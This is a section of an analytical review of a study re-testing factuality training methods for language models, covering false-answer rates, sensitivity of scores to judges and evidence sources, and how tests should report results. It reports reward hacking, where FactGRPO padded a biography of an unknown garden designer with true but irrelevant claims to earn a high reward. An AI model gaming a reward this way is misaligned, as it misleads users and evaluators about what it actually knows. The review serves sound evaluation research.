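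The SimpleQA results are more alarming than the conclusion suggests. FactGRPO and FAITH had higher accuracy than the untrained model, and FactGRPO had the best F score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. But FactGRPO gave more than three times as many false answers as the untrained model, and FAITH gave six times as many. If a point is deducted for each error, FactGRPO scores −48 and FAITH −90, compared with −12 for the untrained model. All six models would have scored higher under this rule by refusing every question. FLAME scores best, at −8.5, because it abstained more often and lost almost no right answers.

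The rewards caused little of this. Four of the methods first train the model to imitate examples in a separate stage, and the researchers also tested those models after that stage, before the factuality training. FactGRPO already gave 53% false answers on SimpleQA after imitation alone. The later stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points for any method, and changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. The researchers think this is because imitation fixes the format and length of answers, which leaves the reward little to change. Brief training with small adapters would produce the same pattern, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the examples than about the effect of the rewards.

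The study is fair evidence that these recipes are fragile, because its tests could detect a change of 0.017 in F1, enough to pick up gains of the published size. But it is weak evidence that factuality rewards can't work. The researchers trained each method once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model, and FactGRPO again got only a tenth of its published training. FLAME depends on a model learning from its own text, but here the model learned from the text of an older 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers tested the released FactAlign and KnowRL models in their original setups, both produced the gains their developers had reported, though KnowRL's measure is open to question. The study didn't include TruthRL or Binary RAR.

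### How much depends on the measurement

Amatya and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and varied how they scored them.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check claims against the subject's Wikipedia article, not web search | Biography precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1 falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
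| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA verdicts change |

On biographies, three of the five methods came within two points of the untrained model's precision, so most of these choices affect the score more than the training did. Changing $K$ moves the long-answer models up or down together and mostly preserves their order. The two judges disagreed about many answers, but both found the large drops for FactGRPO and FAITH on TruthfulQA. The source of evidence is a bigger problem for comparing methods because it changed the ranking. FactGRPO and FLAME were slightly below the untrained model with web search and above it with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and a true claim that the evidence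 doesn't mention counts the same as a false one.

The paper's main example of reward hacking is irrelevant claims. In FactGRPO's first run, before the team added the relevance term, the model padded its answers much as Meta's model had when asked about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of a garden designer it had no information about, it described what garden designers do and received 0.93 from the factuality part of the reward. The model behaved much the same in a rerun with the relevance judge, because winning the judge's comparison adds only 0.1 to the reward.

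The reward clearly favors padding answers with true but irrelevant claims, but it is much less clear whether this short training run taught the model to do so. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that answered at length, which ranged from 36% to 46%. Removing irrelevant claims from biographies lowered precision by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 points for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the drop was larger for FactGRPO, at 15.3 points against 12.7.

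Two members of the team also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where both gave the same label, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims in that sample did have support. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the falls of 4 to 15 points are upper limits. The hand labels are imperfect too, since the two people agreed on support only 78% of the time.

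Such errors can also distort training, as they probably did with TruthRL's rule-based verifier. If a search misses the evidence for true claims, the policy will tend to drop obscure facts and keep well-documented ones. Its measured precision would then rise, even though some of the claims it stopped making were true.

### What a sound test of a penalty would report

The basic comparison, as with toxicity, is between policies that differ only in the penalty. It should also include the model just before reinforcement learning, since the five rebuilt methods made most of their changes before that stage. Each version needs several training runs. With 1,000 questions and a false-answer rate of 15%, random selection of questions gives a standard error of about one percentage point, and differences between training runs add to that.

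For short questions, researchers should report the numbers of correct, false and abstaining responses out of all questions. Readers can then compute any score from these counts and check whether the model does better than one that refuses every question. Researchers can also run the questions again and require an answer to each, as Binary RAR's developers did on PopQA. This shows whether the model can still give the correct answers it could give before training.

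For long answers, researchers should report three counts per response: relevant claims with support, relevant claims without it, and irrelevant claims. An F1 score adds little to these, and researchers who report one should fix $K$ before seeing the results. The judge and the evidence should differ from those used in training, and a second source of evidence would show whether the ranking holds. People should then check a sample of the verdicts, especially the rejected claims, where VeriScore made most of its mistakes. They need a label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so that a failed search doesn't count as a false statement.
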